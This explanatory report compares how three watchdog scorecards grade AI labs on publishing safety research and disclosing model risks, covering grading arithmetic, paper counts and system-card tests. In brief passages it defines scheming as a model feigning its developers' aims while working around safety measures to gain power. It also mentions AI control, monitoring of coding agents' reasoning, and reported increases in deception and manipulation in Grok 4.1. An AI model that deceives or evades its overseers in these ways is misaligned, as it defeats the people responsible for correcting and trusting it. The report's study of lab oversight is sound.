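# How watchdog scorecards grade AI labs on publishing safety research and risk findings

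## The three scorecards and how each arrives at a grade

AI safety scorecards are published comparisons in which outsiders grade AI labs, the companies that build advanced AI, on how they handle the dangers of their own models. Three of them date from 2024: the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, and SaferAI's risk management ratings. They cover topics from computer security to military contracts, and each gives labs credit for publishing their safety research and reporting what they have learned about their models' risks. The labs include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in China.

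Labs can publish or withhold several kinds of material. Safety research is work on how to make AI systems safe or detect danger in them, for instance by examining what happens inside a model (interpretability). It is useful to competitors and rarely embarrasses anyone. Findings about a particular model are more awkward. Many come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do seriously harmful things, such as help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Labs report these tests and their safeguards in a system card, which some labs call a model card, published with the model. A safety framework, written earlier in the process, is a lab's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a stated threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Labs also learn of incidents after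 release, and may or may not tell governments, other labs or the public.

A lab can publish a system card and still leave a lot out. It can report that a model lacked some dangerous ability without explaining how hard the testers tried to draw it out (known as elicitation). It can also bring in outside evaluators but keep the right to approve what they publish. The law has begun to limit this discretion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) maps its criteria onto the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and onto state laws in California, New York and Illinois, some of them in force and others on the way. On AI Lab Watch, however, Stein-Perlman asks labs to hold back some of the research that makes models more capable, while sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities.

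The Future of Life Institute grades labs because it thinks competition may reward profit over safety. It tries to make safety practices visible and comparable, in the hope that a poor grade will hurt a lab's reputation. Stein-Perlman argues for publishing safety research because a method that one lab publishes can make the others safer too.

### Who runs the scorecards and where they stand

The Future of Life Institute is an independent nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, mainly AI. It takes donations, makes grants, and holds policy positions, some of which it uses in its grading. For example, one criterion in the Index is whether a lab has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable.

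United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* dates the first edition of the Index to December 11, 2024, although the Future of Life Institute lists it under November. It graded six labs, with Anthropic highest at a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at a D+, and Meta at an F. The second edition, in July 2025, covered seven labs, and its best overall score was 2.64, a C+, according to the Future of Life Institute. Cumming (2025) announced the third edition's results for eight labs on December 2, 2025, in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, came out in July 2026, covers nine labs, and is the latest as of October 2026. No lab has scored above a C+ in any edition.

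AI Lab Watch is a much smaller operation. Stein-Perlman launched it in April 2024 as a one-person project with no funding, legal entity or affiliation. He thought the site was bad at attracting public attention, and he expected an established organization to make a version soon with recognized experts and a set procedure. The first Index appeared about eight months after the launch.

Stein-Perlman announced a new version of the scorecard in his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, on May 26, 2025. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he had redone the content from scratch. The rebuilt site covered seven labs: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. He was also building a companion site only about dangerous-capability evaluations, which he described in *I made a new safety scorecard* as approximately the only analysis of its kind that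 he knew of. In September 2025 he posted a notice that he no longer maintained AI Lab Watch but might return to it or hand it to someone else. Its scores therefore describe the labs as they were in mid-2025, several generations of models ago.

SaferAI, a nonprofit research organization specializing in AI risk management, published its first ratings in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest update to July 2026. SaferAI's analysts read each lab's published safety framework and score it in four areas: how the lab identifies risks, how it analyzes them and sets thresholds, how it treats them, and who inside the lab is responsible. The combined score is a rating of the written policy, so how a lab carries out that policy matters much less than it does in the Index or AI Lab Watch.

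### From evidence to letter grades in the AI Safety Index

The institute first chooses which labs to grade. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff checked Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models, on April 11, 2026, and asked which developers of top models were still investing in new ones. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research.

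The Summer 2026 edition grades labs on 37 criteria, which the institute calls indicators. Each is one item of evidence, such as published safety research or a whistleblowing policy. Thirty-five carry over from the winter edition, and the two new ones cover a lab's record on major safety incidents and its military work. The indicators are grouped into six domains, and each lab gets one letter grade per domain. The table lists the domains with Anthropic's grades and their values on the American grade-point scale, which runs from 4.3 for an A+ through 4.0 for an A and 3.7 for an A- down to 0 for an F.

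| Domain | Indicators | Main contents | Anthropic's grade | Grade points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, outside testing, bug bounties | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents, military use | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The lab's written policy on severe risks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy, internal monitoring, published safety research, support for outside researchers | D+ | 1.3 |
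| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | System prompts, behavior specifications, voluntary codes, incident reporting, positions on regulation | B+ | 3.3 |

The Information Sharing grade leaves out much of the evidence about how open a lab is. Published safety research counts under Existential Safety. Disclosure about dangerous-capability evaluations, including how the lab elicited the abilities it was testing for, counts under Risk Assessment. Information Sharing does cover the reporting of serious incidents to governments, but it also covers matters such as whether a lab has signed a voluntary code and whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire.

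Once the indicators are fixed, staff collect evidence in two ways, mostly through desk research. They read system cards, research papers, policy documents, company blog posts and interviews with executives, then add benchmark results, news reports and assessments by independent research organizations. They prefer a lab's own documents to secondary accounts, but use investigative journalism where it has uncovered something a lab had not disclosed.

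The other source is a 35-question survey, which the institute emailed to the labs on April 20, 2026. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing. Others cover internal use of new models and outside testing before release. For this edition, the institute added detail on the outside testers' independence, asking labs to state any financial or governance ties to them. Five of the nine labs replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

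Evidence collection stopped on June 3, 2026, so nothing that labs published or journalists uncovered after that day could affect the grades.

On the same day, seven outside reviewers received the evidence as grading sheets. The sheets describe what each indicator covers, why it is included, and what staff found about each lab. They also include background on Chinese regulation, so that reviewers who know the American and European setting do not misread a lack of voluntary publication in China. The reviewers volunteered their time. Six work at universities, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest,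 and acknowledges that their backgrounds shape their judgments.

The institute assigns reviewers to domains according to their expertise, and each reviewer gives every lab one letter grade for each assigned domain. The grades are set against an absolute standard, so every lab could in principle fail. Reviewers decide for themselves how to weigh the indicators within a domain. In Existential Safety, one reviewer may give the most weight to published research, while another may care mainly whether the lab has a credible plan for controlling systems smarter than people. Reviewers can add written comments, some of which the institute quotes, but it keeps their individual grades confidential.

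Staff average the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then average the six domain scores with equal weight to get the overall score.

Under this procedure, an outsider cannot work out how much a lab gained or lost by publishing its research, because reviewers can weigh indicators differently and their weights are not public. If a reviewer weighed them equally, published safety research, as one of four indicators in its domain, would account for one twenty-fourth of the overall score, or about 4%. Incident reporting, as one of ten in its domain, would account for one sixtieth, or less than 2%. With unequal weights, Google DeepMind's D in Existential Safety could reflect strong approval of its papers and strong disapproval of its plans. There is some evidence of this. The institute reports that the three leading labs beat the others in this domain only because of their research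 records and their support for outside researchers, while reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit safety strategy.

The institute acknowledges that labs control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell a lab with poor practices from one that has good practices but discloses little about them. Its staff also cannot verify individual claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful. They left out some important matters because there was too little public evidence, such as how much labs spend on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft.

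### The arithmetic, with Anthropic as the example

Anthropic's six letter grades in the table above are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 grade points. Their average is 2.55, but the published overall score is 2.66.

The gap arises because the institute averages the domain scores before it turns them into letters, and it rounds down when it assigns the letters. A domain score of 2.65 would appear as a C+ (2.3), although it is nearer to a B- (2.7). The overall grades are rounded down too. In the results table, OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C, although the nearest letter is a C+, and xAI's 0.65 appears as an F, although the nearest is a D-. Averaging the letters gives too low a figure for all nine labs. It can also put labs in the wrong order. Alibaba Cloud's letters average 0.68 and Z.ai's average 0.57, but their published scores are 0.87 and 0.88.

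Rounding also hides who leads a domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but the institute reports that OpenAI leads, so its unrounded score must be higher.

The full report contradicts itself on OpenAI's overall grade. The results text gives the lab a C+ with a score of 2.28, and the table directly below it gives a C with the same score. The two-page summary has a C, and so does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A C is also what rounding down produces, since a C+ starts at 2.3, so the C+ in the text is probably a slip. (Another loose statement in the report is that no lab exceeds a C- in Existential Safety. The highest grade in the table is a D+.)

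OpenAI is two hundredths of a point short of a better letter grade, so its change since the winter should be read cautiously. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI had 2.31 and a C+. The new table marks the 0.03 drop with a downward arrow. If three reviewers grade a domain and one of them moves a lab from C+ to C, the domain score falls by 0.1 and the overall score by about 0.017. Two such changes would more than account for OpenAI's decline. If all seven reviewers graded the domain, it would take four or five.

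The panel had changed too. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, who sat on the winter panel of eight, were not on the summer panel, and Robert Trager joined. The institute had also added its two new indicators to Current Harms. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is therefore very weak evidence that the lab did anything differently. Larger changes deserve more attention. DeepSeek fell from 1.02 to 0.47 and xAI from 1.17 to 0.65, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32, and a few borderline judgments could hardly account for shifts of that size. But even these shifts may partly reflect changes in the questions or the panel rather than in the labs' openness.

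### Percentages and weights in AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman listed actions that labs could take to reduce extreme risks, collected public information on whether they had taken them, and gave each lab a percentage on each criterion, without using a panel or letter grades. He grouped the criteria into seven categories. He weighted both criteria and categories by how important he thought they were for safety at the time and how much he could learn about them from the available evidence. The table gives the category weights as of July 13, 2025, with Anthropic's scores. Multiplying a category's weight by its score gives the points it adds to the total.

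| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 |

The points come to a little over 27, which matches the published total of 27%.

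In the category names, "scheming" means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working around their safety measures to gain power. "Extreme security" means protecting model weights and code against the most capable state-level hackers. "Boosting safety research" covers both publishing research on extreme risks and helping outside researchers through mentoring and deep access to models, so a lab can earn points in that category without publishing a paper.

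Two AI Lab Watch categories, boosting safety research and risk information sharing, measure openness. Together they carry 22% of the weight but account for a larger share of the points labs earn. They supply about 12 of Anthropic's 27 points, roughly 45%, and the proportion is similar for OpenAI and slightly lower for Google DeepMind. Nearly all of Meta's 5% comes from the research category. About three quarters of xAI's 3% comes from risk information sharing, where it scored 28%, compared with zero for research. Labs score close to zero on scheming and security, which together carry a third of the weight, so the categories in which they have done something determine the ranking.

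Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights behind his percentages largely judgment calls and wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". When readers of his announcement asked why he then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information. One clear advantage of his system over the Index is that anyone can see the category weights and recalculate the total with different ones. Its drawback is that every judgment comes from one person, with no panel to average out his mistakes or particular worries.

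Some scores changed slightly before he stopped. For example, OpenAI's score for misuse prevention rose from 5% in July to 9% in the later version of the site. That category has a weight of 12%, so the rise added about half a percentage point to OpenAI's total.

### The latest results side by side

The next table puts the overall grades from the Summer 2026 Index next to the AI Lab Watch totals of July 2025.

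| Lab | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (evidence to June 3, 2026) | AI Lab Watch, July 13, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 27% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 21% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 5% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | not covered |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | not covered |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 3% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 1% |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not covered |
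| Microsoft | not covered | 3% |

The scores in one column can't be converted into the other because the scorecards measure different things. Anthropic's 2.66 is a little over 60% of the maximum on the institute's scale, more than twice its percentage on AI Lab Watch, but this does not mean that the lab improved in the eleven months between the two grades or that the institute's panel is lenient. A lab can raise its Index grade with good privacy protection, watermarks on AI-generated content or a sound whistleblowing policy, none of which is a category on AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman asked mainly whether labs were ready for catastrophic misuse and for models that resist control, and he found almost none of the necessary work had been done. SaferAI mainly assesses a lab's published framework, so a well-written policy can score well even if the lab's system cards are thin, and a lab that has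 published no framework gives SaferAI little to rate. As of June 2026, four of the nine labs in the Index (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had not published one.

The six labs that appear in both columns, however, rank in nearly the same order. The only disagreement is over second place, which goes to OpenAI in the Index and to Google DeepMind on AI Lab Watch. One might take that as confirmation, since the two efforts were separate, used different methods and came almost a year apart.

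### Borrowing between the scorecards

The scorecards overlap, and the Future of Life Institute sets out what it took from each of the others. All four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain come from SaferAI, which also shared the evidence it had gathered on labs' policies. The institute's own reviewers did the scoring. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so a sixth of each lab's result depends on SaferAI's view of what a good framework should contain. If SaferAI and the Index both fault a lab for vague thresholds, they are to some extent applying the same test.

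The institute took a list of labs' published safety research from AI Lab Watch and uses it for one of the four indicators in Existential Safety. Staff added research that appeared after Stein-Perlman's last update and work from labs he had not covered. His site had not been updated for almost nine months by the evidence cut-off in June 2026, so the institute compiled the recent part of the list itself. An earlier paper that he overlooked or chose to leave out could easily be missing from the Index too.

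This borrowing is sensible because SaferAI knows more about risk management than most of the people who might otherwise write the criteria, and three groups compiling the same list of papers would waste much effort. But because of it, agreement among the scorecards should count for less than agreement among independent ones.

The labs are a larger source that all three scorecards share. Stein-Perlman worked from public information, SaferAI reads published policies, and the institute also sends labs an optional questionnaire. If a lab kept a risk finding out of its system card and no journalist or whistleblower revealed it, the finding would be missing from all three.

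## Counting the safety research that labs publish

AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index both use Stein-Perlman's list of papers when crediting labs for publishing safety research. The number of papers a lab publishes does not directly affect its SaferAI rating.

### The research category on AI Lab Watch

The "boosting safety research" category on AI Lab Watch, which carries 14% of the total weight, covers both published work and help for outside researchers. That help includes deeper access to models than ordinary customers get, such as the right to retrain a model or study a version without its safeguards.

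The table below gives each lab's score and the points that score added to the lab's total. The last column, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), gives the number of papers on the list in mid-June 2025, about a month before the date of the scores.

| Lab | Score, July 2025 | Points added (out of 14) | Papers listed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 68% | 9.5 | 32 |
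| Google DeepMind | 56% | 7.8 | 28 |
| OpenAI | 37% | 5.2 | 12 |
| Meta | 28% | 3.9 | 6 |
| Microsoft | 15% | 2.1 | not covered |
| DeepSeek | 8% | 1.1 | 0 |
| xAI | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's 68% and Google DeepMind's 56% are the two highest scores in any category on the site. Google DeepMind led OpenAI by about 3.6 points overall, and 2.7 of those points came from research. That helps explain why Google DeepMind came second on AI Lab Watch but third in the Index, where research has a smaller weight.

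The scores follow the same order as the paper counts but aren't proportional to them. Anthropic had more than five times as many papers as Meta but less than two and a half times its score, and DeepSeek got 8% with no papers. This is probably because DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download the weights of their best models, which gives outside researchers a form of deep access.

When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader objected that the percentages were guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. OpenAI's research score is 37%, which combines papers, mentoring and model access, so anyone who wants to know how much OpenAI published has to check the list itself.

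### How the list began

Stein-Perlman introduced the list in a post called *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*. He wanted to collect research from the leading labs that was relevant to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. He built partly on an earlier collection by Oscar Delaney and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and described his version as pickier and more focused on existential risk.

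He originally planned to have AI safety researchers score every paper, so that he could compare labs on the quality of their output as well as the quantity. He gave this up, mainly because he expected trouble finding people to do it. He also warned readers that the spreadsheet was unreliable at that point and that his decisions about what to include were somewhat inconsistent, and he asked them to send corrections.

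### What the Index counts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has an indicator called "Technical AI Safety Research", one of four in the Existential Safety domain. It consists of work that is plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misuse or from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The institute names several kinds of research that qualify:

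- mechanistic interpretability, or research on a model's inner workings
- scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models on tasks that people can't easily check
- unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model
- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem
- evaluations of dangerous capabilities or of alignment

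Substantial releases other than papers, such as code, data, tools or model weights, also qualify, but labs almost always publish these as part of a paper.

The institute excludes research that mainly makes models more capable, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and model cards. Excluding model cards matters most for openness about risk. If a lab tests whether its new model can help build a weapon, the test can count if the lab publishes it as a research paper, but not if the results appear only in the model card. The exclusion keeps the indicator from overlapping with Risk Assessment, where reviewers look at the tests in model cards, but it also means a lab can publish many papers and still say little about the models it sells.

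Stein-Perlman's data runs to July 2025. The institute's staff added work released through May 31, 2026, three days before they stopped collecting evidence. They also searched for papers from DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Reviewers received the table below, with a link to the full list.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to May 31) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
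| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nine labs have 127 entries, of which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 114, or about 90%. The 2026 column covers only five months. If each lab kept the same pace all year, Anthropic would end with about 19 papers, Google DeepMind with 17, OpenAI with 12 and Meta with 7. That would be slightly fewer than in 2025 for Anthropic and clearly more for the other three, although the numbers are so small that a few papers either way would change these comparisons.

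The 2025 column also needs some caution. Stein-Perlman decided what belonged on the list for the first half of the year, and the institute's staff decided for most of the second half. He had called his own rules unclear, so the staff could hardly have applied them exactly. Part of any difference between the two halves may come from the switch in compilers.

### Two figures that changed between editions

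Most of the older figures in the 2026 table match those in the Summer 2025 edition. However, Anthropic's count for 2023 fell from 12 papers to 7, and OpenAI's count for 2024 rose from 7 to 12. The institute gives no explanation for these changes alongside the new table.

The numbers 12 and 7 have swapped places, as they would in a copying error, although staff may instead have removed five Anthropic papers that no longer seemed relevant and found five OpenAI papers that Stein-Perlman had missed. The new totals match the changed figures, so any error happened before anyone calculated the totals. If there was an error, the correct totals would be 51 for Anthropic and 23 for OpenAI. The order of the labs would stay the same, but Anthropic would have more than twice as many papers as OpenAI.

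The change also distorts comparisons over time. In the entries for 2025 and 2026 alone, Anthropic added 19 papers, Google DeepMind 12, OpenAI 11 and Meta 3. But OpenAI's total rose by 16 between the two summers and Anthropic's by 14, which makes it look as if OpenAI had published more.

### How much the papers affect the grade

Reviewers' weights are not public, so the research indicator's effect on a lab's overall score can only be estimated roughly. If every reviewer weighted the four indicators equally, a lab that improved its research grade from an F to an A would gain 4 grade points on that indicator, and its domain score would rise by a quarter of that, or 1.0. Since the institute averages six domains, the overall score would rise by about 0.17.

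That would raise xAI's overall score from 0.65 to about 0.82, enough to turn its F into a D-. DeepSeek and Mistral would still fail. Papers could count for more on AI Lab Watch, where full marks for research, including help for outsiders, would have raised xAI's score from 3% to 17%, the same as OpenAI's.

To test whether the number of papers matters, the next table compares the counts with the Existential Safety grades in three editions, including the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

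| Lab | Papers, Summer 2025 | Grade, Summer 2025 | Grade, Winter 2025 | Papers, Summer 2026 | Grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32 | D | D | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 28 | D- | D | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 12 | F | D | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | 6 | F | F | 9 | F |

In the summer of 2025, the labs with more papers had better grades. By the winter the three leaders were level, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was ahead of Google DeepMind despite having 12 fewer papers (17 fewer if the two changed figures are an error). Meta, with nine papers, and Alibaba Cloud, with four, both got an F, the same grade as four labs with no papers. The institute rounds domain scores down, so any score below 0.7 appears as an F, and Meta's papers may have earned it a few tenths of a point that the letter doesn't show.

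OpenAI may have gained its lead through another indicator in the domain, on how labs monitor their own use of AI, though this is only a guess. The institute found that OpenAI had described a working system that reviews what its coding agents do inside the company, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Google DeepMind had only said in its framework that it would add such safeguards if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable. A reviewer who cared more about safeguards in use than about papers would have had a reason to prefer OpenAI.

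Support for outside researchers, the fourth indicator, is a less likely explanation, because Google DeepMind looks at least as generous as OpenAI. The institute says Google DeepMind has a fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, although its link for this leads to a third-party website. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, and offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits for using its models. Anthropic usually offers the same amount in credits and also runs a four-month fellowship with funding and mentoring. All three supply mentors to MATS, a program that trains new safety researchers. They are more sparing with deep access to their models. Anthropic reserves it for a very limited number of partners who test models before release, and OpenAI for trusted outside assessors. The institute found no grants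 or mentoring at Meta, which did give outside evaluators early access to versions of its Muse Spark model, and no support at xAI. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral also offer no grants or mentoring, and all four got an F for the domain even though they release model weights that anyone can study. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training.

The instructions to reviewers also give them little reason to count papers. The grading scale for Existential Safety describes how good a lab's strategy is and does not contain the word "publication". An A requires a comprehensive strategy with "research plans for alignment and loss-of-control prevention", the description of a C includes a "research focus", and a D means a weak strategy with "minimal evidence of technical rigor". Papers can serve as evidence of rigor or focus, but a lab could in principle meet every description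 on the scale with research it never published. A lab that had published a hundred papers but had no strategy would fit the description of an F, "No credible strategy". Meta is close to this case, since the institute found no existential safety strategy there.

The grading scale had also become easier since the summer of 2025. A D then meant that a lab's strategy "may prevent catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI", and an F meant that it was unlikely to. In the 2026 edition, a D requires only a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans. All three leading labs had published more papers and received higher grades in 2026 than a year earlier, but the looser wording could explain the higher grades just as well.

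The institute does, however, attribute the three leaders' advantage in this domain to research and support for outsiders, so a long record of published research may well help lift a lab out of the F range. Among labs with such a record, the number of papers seems to matter much less, and the subject of the research may matter more. Reviewers questioned two of the most common approaches, interpretability and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, on the grounds that "detection is not prevention". The institute counts an interpretability paper like any other, but reviewers who hold that view would probably give the lab less credit for it.

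### What a count of papers misses

Stein-Perlman himself called counting papers "crude" in a comment on the discussion page *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. A minor experiment counts the same as a method that other labs adopt, and useful releases that aren't papers may not count at all. He still thought counting was the best available technique, perhaps along with asking friends for their impressions.

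Large labs also have an advantage. Stein-Perlman argued that a small lab deserves more credit than a large one for publishing the same amount, but he found lab size too hard to measure and made no adjustment. The Index doesn't adjust for size either. Its table lists Mistral beside Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the largest companies in the world, without showing how many people at each could have written a safety paper.

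Joint papers are harder to count because someone has to decide whose they are. Stein-Perlman mostly left out collaborations between labs and outside researchers, including work from MATS, and called his lack of a principled policy "pretty bad". Leaving them out makes a lab whose staff often write with university researchers look less productive than one whose staff write mainly with each other. Yet one could argue that joint papers are the more open kind of research, since people outside the lab saw the work before it came out. But if every lab with one author on a paper got full credit, a lab could raise its rank by contributing very little to many projects.

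xAI shows how much can depend on affiliation. The 2025 edition noted that its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, publishes research, but not formally for xAI. The lab's count is therefore zero. That seems right if the purpose is to judge what xAI pays for and approves, but a zero doesn't mean that nobody connected with the lab does such work.

Blog posts and other informal publications cause a different problem, which the earlier IAPS collection ran into. One reader pointed out that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers on mechanistic interpretability for the period. The compilers replied that most of the missing papers had not turned up in their keyword search of titles or through links on the labs' own websites. They decided not to add the papers, because doing so for one lab after a complaint would have been unfair to the others. However, they had included Anthropic's "Circuit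 Updates", a series of informal research notes, because Anthropic's website listed it as a paper and they preferred to accept each lab's own definition of a paper.

This rule was consistent, but it let labs influence their own counts by what they chose to call a paper. Stein-Perlman tried to include valuable work in other forms, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. Important work also appears in blog posts. In December 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used two online posts to explain why it was giving up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole neural networks and turning to more practical methods. The institute cites both posts as evidence about the lab's strategy. Other labs might learn as much from that decision as from a typical paper.

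A total also doesn't show what the papers are about. Another reader of the IAPS work noticed that it had found no papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. Two labs with ten papers each would look equal in the table even if one had covered all the main problems and the other had written only about unlearning.

Even a perfect list of published research would not show which labs deserve praise. Stein-Perlman thought most of the credit for a paper belongs to the researchers who wrote it, though the lab helps by paying them and giving them access to powerful models. In his view, measuring the value of a lab's output mostly shows whether good researchers want to work there.

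He published the list anyway, hoping to tell people in AI safety what the labs had produced, make the general situation easy for outsiders to see, and encourage labs to publish more good work. Labs may need that encouragement because a lab that publishes a safety method bears the cost of developing it, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. Labs will therefore tend to publish too little unless they get something in return, such as a better reputation. The Future of Life Institute adds that publication lets outsiders check the research. A rough count may be good enough for these purposes, especially as anyone can open the list and point out a missing paper, which isn't possible with a reviewer's confidential grade. The count's problems could explain a difference between 46 papers and 40, but the difference between 46 and none is far too large for that.

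Even a corrected list would leave out research that labs withhold. Forty published papers could be nearly everything a lab has found or a small and flattering part of it. Stein-Perlman noted that labs reduce the value of their researchers' work when they make them publish less, but his list includes only published work. A count therefore reveals little about the research inside a lab. Z.ai's count is zero, but the institute credits it with some safety research built into its products, and Z.ai reported a safety center with more than ten technical staff, whose work includes blocking attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

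Labs may also have a motive to avoid certain subjects. According to one reader's summary, the IAPS work suggested that labs might be nervous about model organisms of misalignment, because evidence that AI systems can develop worrying properties could lead to new regulation. If so, the papers missing from the list are more likely to contain bad news than the papers on it.

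## Grading what labs disclose about risks in their models

The AI Safety Index grades test results for particular models under Risk Assessment and incident reporting under Information Sharing. Labs describe their own tests in much more detail than what outsiders found or whom they would warn.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a lab systematically tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The institute prioritizes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that improve themselves, and deception or misaligned goals. Staff take the evidence from system cards. They consider only models released to customers, because labs disclose too little about the models they use internally.

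For each lab's flagship model, staff record what the lab concluded about the risk and why, which tests it ran, and how it ran them. They also note whether the lab released the version it had tested. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of tests but described the changes. Z.ai released the version of GLM-5 it had tested but gave no details of the tests.

System cards can differ a lot, as those from OpenAI and xAI show. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI described seven sets of its own biology tests. One had three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols, and OpenAI compared the model's answers with those of 12 people with PhDs, whose 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. OpenAI concluded that the model had "High" but not "Critical" biological capability, as its safety framework defines those levels. For Grok 4.1, xAI gave results on five kinds of biology and chemistry questions and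 compared them with other models' results, but didn't assign the model a risk level. xAI reported no tests of whether the model could automate AI research. It did report that deception and manipulation had both increased.

The system cards for DeepSeek's, Alibaba Cloud's and Mistral's flagship models mention no such tests. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in real software, but presented the score as an achievement. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the danger of Claude Opus 4.7. The institute treats Z.ai's score as unrelated to risk assessment.

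The leading labs' disclosures also have gaps. OpenAI reported no tests of whether GPT-5.5 could manipulate people. In its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind refers readers to a longer report on the model's predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and much of the detail about the newer model comes from that report.

A separate indicator covers how clearly a lab explains its elicitation, meaning how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, since a model's low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Labs can earn credit for describing how they gave the model more attempts or computing time, gave it tools, or tested a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Meta reported all three for Muse Spark. On one cybersecurity benchmark, it allowed up to 30 attempts and gave its agent a full set of hacking tools. xAI said only that it tested Grok 4.1 without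 safeguards. Both labs get some credit, although a list of methods doesn't show how well the testers used them.

Another indicator covers human uplift trials, in which researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without help from a model. The institute found none for the nine flagship models. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7.

The grading scale for Risk Assessment considers both how well a lab tests its model and how dangerous the model is. An A requires comprehensive tests, independent review and "no serious harm potential". A reviewer who followed the scale literally could not give an A to a lab that tested its model thoroughly and published an alarming result. Reviewers may interpret the scale more generously, but their individual grades are confidential, so labs can't be sure that candor will help them.

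### Independent review of the lab's own tests

The institute also checks whether a lab has hired outside experts to review its internal tests. These experts would verify that the lab had reported its procedures and results accurately, then judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the lab had interpreted them correctly. The institute wants to know who the reviewers were, what conflicts of interest they had, which data and logs they saw, and whether their findings were published unredacted.

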